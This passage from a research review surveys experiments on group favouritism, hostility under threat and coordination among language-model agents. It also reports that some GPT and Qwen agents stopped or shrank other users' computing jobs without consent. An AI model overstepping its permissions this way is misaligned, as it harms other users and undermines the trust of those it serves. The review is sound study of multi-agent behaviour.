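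In earlier studies of this kind, the agent had to hand out all the points, so it lost nothing by giving. Chen compared that task with one in which an agent could keep points for itself. The table shows how much a visible group label increased favouritism when the agent had no history, and how much the history increased it further when the agent could keep points for itself.

| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly |
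|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

A meaningless label was enough to make GPT-5.6 Terra give nearly everything to its own side when it lost no points by giving. When giving meant losing points, most of that effect disappeared, and the same happened with all twelve OpenAI models that had shown a large one. When Chen removed only the sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from over half to a quarter. It fell to zero once the agent could keep points. Models seem more inclined to act the part of a group member when they have no points of their own to lose.

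History had the larger effect once giving was costly. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models showed an effect of about 3.5 to 8 points, which extended to newcomers who carried a group label but had never dealt with the agent. In smaller models, the size of the effect depended on the prompt's wording, and a plain-prose prompt removed it from GPT-4.1 mini. Nine stronger models favoured their own group under every wording.

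Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones to find out what the agents were responding to. In one history each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. In the fourth, each group generally favoured itself, but the insider the agent was judging had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. Giving reduced the giver's own payoff in these tests, and Chen hid the labels, though agents could still recognise individuals.

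| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

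Favouritism fell close to zero in every model when agents saw a history of their group treating both groups equally, and a history of generosity towards the other group made them favour that group instead. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do, and that in stronger models an individual's record overrides the group's. This makes it unlikely that the agents have a built-in loyalty that a rival could trigger.

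GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points evenly when they played the ten rounds themselves. Astra's even splits persisted because every agent started with one, and so every agent saw an even-handed group. When Chen showed it an invented history of favouritism, it copied the favouritism instead. Opus 5.5 copied a history of generosity towards the other group but hardly copied one of favouritism towards its own. These results are a reason not to apply Tonini and Galke's figures to newer models, since the three models they used were small ones from 2025.

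Favouritism in Chen's task also doesn't show that an agent disregards outsiders, since it requires only that the agent value an outsider's points less than a teammate's (γ < α). Letting the agent keep points doesn't solve this. An agent with α = 1.2 and γ = 1.1 would still give everything to the teammate, even though it would give up its own points for an outsider if no teammate were available. An even split is easier to interpret, since it is hard to reconcile with disregard for outsiders or hostility towards them.

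### Attacks from outside

Parochial altruism theory predicts that an attack by outsiders should unite a group. In another of Chen's experiments, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. The events were scripted and neither group could win anything, so this was conflict without a contest. Across the fifteen OpenAI models, the attack had no general effect on favouritism (*p* = 0.40). It raised GPT-4o's favouritism towards its own group by 2.4 points and lowered GPT-5.1's by 2.0. Some models gave nearly everything to their own group before the attack, so their favouritism could not increase much.

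GPT-6 Astra's starting scores left plenty of room for an increase. After the attack, its stated attachment to its own group rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to +6, and it changed how it treated the peers it knew. But it gave no more than before to members of its own group whom it had never met. Chen interprets this as a reaction against the attackers rather than attachment to the group.

Agents also left their group when it was attacked. Chen added a neutral third group and let agents spend three of their ten points to change sides. Without an attack, no agents on 13 of the models left. After an attack, every agent on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra left, as did between 30 and 72 percent on several other models, including some that had said they would stay. Most joined the neutral group. Differences in wealth alone had far less effect. In a separate experiment, Chen made 2,304 free offers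 to change groups, and agents on eight models accepted none of them, although some groups were much richer than others. Leibo and colleagues had asked in 2019 what happens to a community under pressure when its members can desert, and in Chen's small groups many agents deserted when attacked.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied threat in a simulated town. Twenty-five agents with different personalities, divided into two arbitrary groups, planned their days, met and talked over three simulated days. The program repeatedly inserted statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into the agents' prompts. Some agents read that the other group threatened their safety and resources (a realistic threat), and others read that it threatened their values and traditions (a symbolic threat).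 Two further conditions used both threats or neither.

Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in a model of hourly rates). Adding a symbolic threat to a realistic one made almost no difference. Both kinds of threat increased agents' bias toward their own group, and symbolic threat seemed to lead to hostile acts only through that bias. Friendly contact between the groups, which arose without prompting, preceded hours with less hostility. Hostility also declined over time, and when the groups were unequal in size and lived apart, the larger group committed more hostile acts.

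Abdurahman and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to each kind of threat and to hostility, and tested these patterns by artificially strengthening them. Strengthening the hostility pattern raised the rated hostility of the model's responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the threat patterns had a much smaller effect. This is evidence that the inserted statements did something more specific than make the model copy the word "threatened".

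No group in the town was competing for anything. The threat existed only as a statement about the agent's own feelings, and for a model, reading that statement repeatedly is close to being told how to behave. Agents in the comparison condition read that they did not feel threatened, which suppressed the threat patterns inside the model, so that condition wasn't neutral. A condition with no statement would show how much of the difference came from one statement raising hostility and how much from the other lowering it. Abdurahman and colleagues also chose models from the Mistral family because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility.

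The experiment supports parochial altruism theory's claim that groups are hostile to outsiders, at least for agents that believe they are in danger. It tests the claim that members make sacrifices for their own group less well. Agents reported more bias towards their own side, but they had no way to help a teammate by giving something up, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done so.

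### Who counts as an outsider

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran an allocation experiment with 64 agents in two groups that did not compete. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, where every gain for one was a loss for the other. The recipients could both belong to the agent's own group, both to the other group, or one to each. The researchers also varied how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

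When both groups consisted of agents, allocators favoured the recipient from their own group, whatever the exchange rate between the two payoffs. The favouritism vanished when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, so this restraint depends on the agents believing that they are dealing with people. In that version, agents made about the same choices as when both recipients belonged to one group.

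The different exchange rates make this a slightly better test of attitudes to outsiders than an even trade. If an outsider loses two points for every point a teammate gains, an agent shifts towards the teammate only if it values the teammate's payoff at more than twice the outsider's. Doing so suggests fairly low concern for outsiders, but not hostility. However, the allocators' choices did not affect their own payoffs, and Chen's results suggest that such tasks exaggerate favouritism. It would be useful to know whether the agents still ignored the other group's losses when helping a teammate reduced their own payoff.

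Labels that give information about a partner may have a different effect from arbitrary ones. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of nine to 25 agents, built on up to five families of open models, worked on tasks with a shared goal. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into clusters with matching labels. Their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent, and they used 55 percent more text to reach a decision. Nothing in the task rewarded taking sides, so this is a case of favouritism harming coordination in groups that had no rival.

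Perceived similarity can also increase cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that two language-model agents typically defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperate more when they are shown a higher similarity score. An agent that believes its partner thinks as it does has a reason to expect the partner to make the same choice. Teammates and rivals in Tonini and Galke's tournament were all copies of the same model, so similarity can't explain why agents treated them differently unless the team labels made teammates seem more alike.

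### Agents that serve different people

An agent can also disregard others because it works for a particular person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users a separate agent and made all the agents draw on one limited resource. They compared this with a single agent, which they call a coordinator, acting for everyone. The separate agents were competing, since the resource could not satisfy every request. But each side had only one agent, so the study does not test whether competition strengthens loyalty between teammates.

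In the first setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome in the first two settings and as the share of successful bookings in the clinic. The separate agents could send each other messages.

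| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of 16. This looks like free-riding, but the idle agents gained nothing, because their own users' jobs also went undone. Paliskara and colleagues think the problem was that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most. Groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value. If the agents had been unwilling to help each other, changing who set priorities probably would not have helped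 so much.

Models differed greatly in how often they interfered with other users' work. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more value than episodes of the same scenario without it, perhaps because stopping a minor job left more of the budget for an important one. Stopping someone else's job therefore doesn't by itself show whether an agent is hostile, indifferent to that user, or trying to do the best for everyone.

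In a fourth setting, a failure to communicate could easily be mistaken for disregard. Personal assistants arranged a shared meal order or a trip for a group in which one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. When separate agents placed an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the request in 94 to 99 percent of episodes but had seen it in only 47 to 67 percent, because agents often ordered before reading their messages.

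Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes in which the agent had not honoured the request, and blocked the purchase until the agent had read every message. Opus 5 agents honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in a plain rerun. Sonnet 5 agents honoured it 62 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent. Many agents that had seemed to ignore another person's wishes had not read them.
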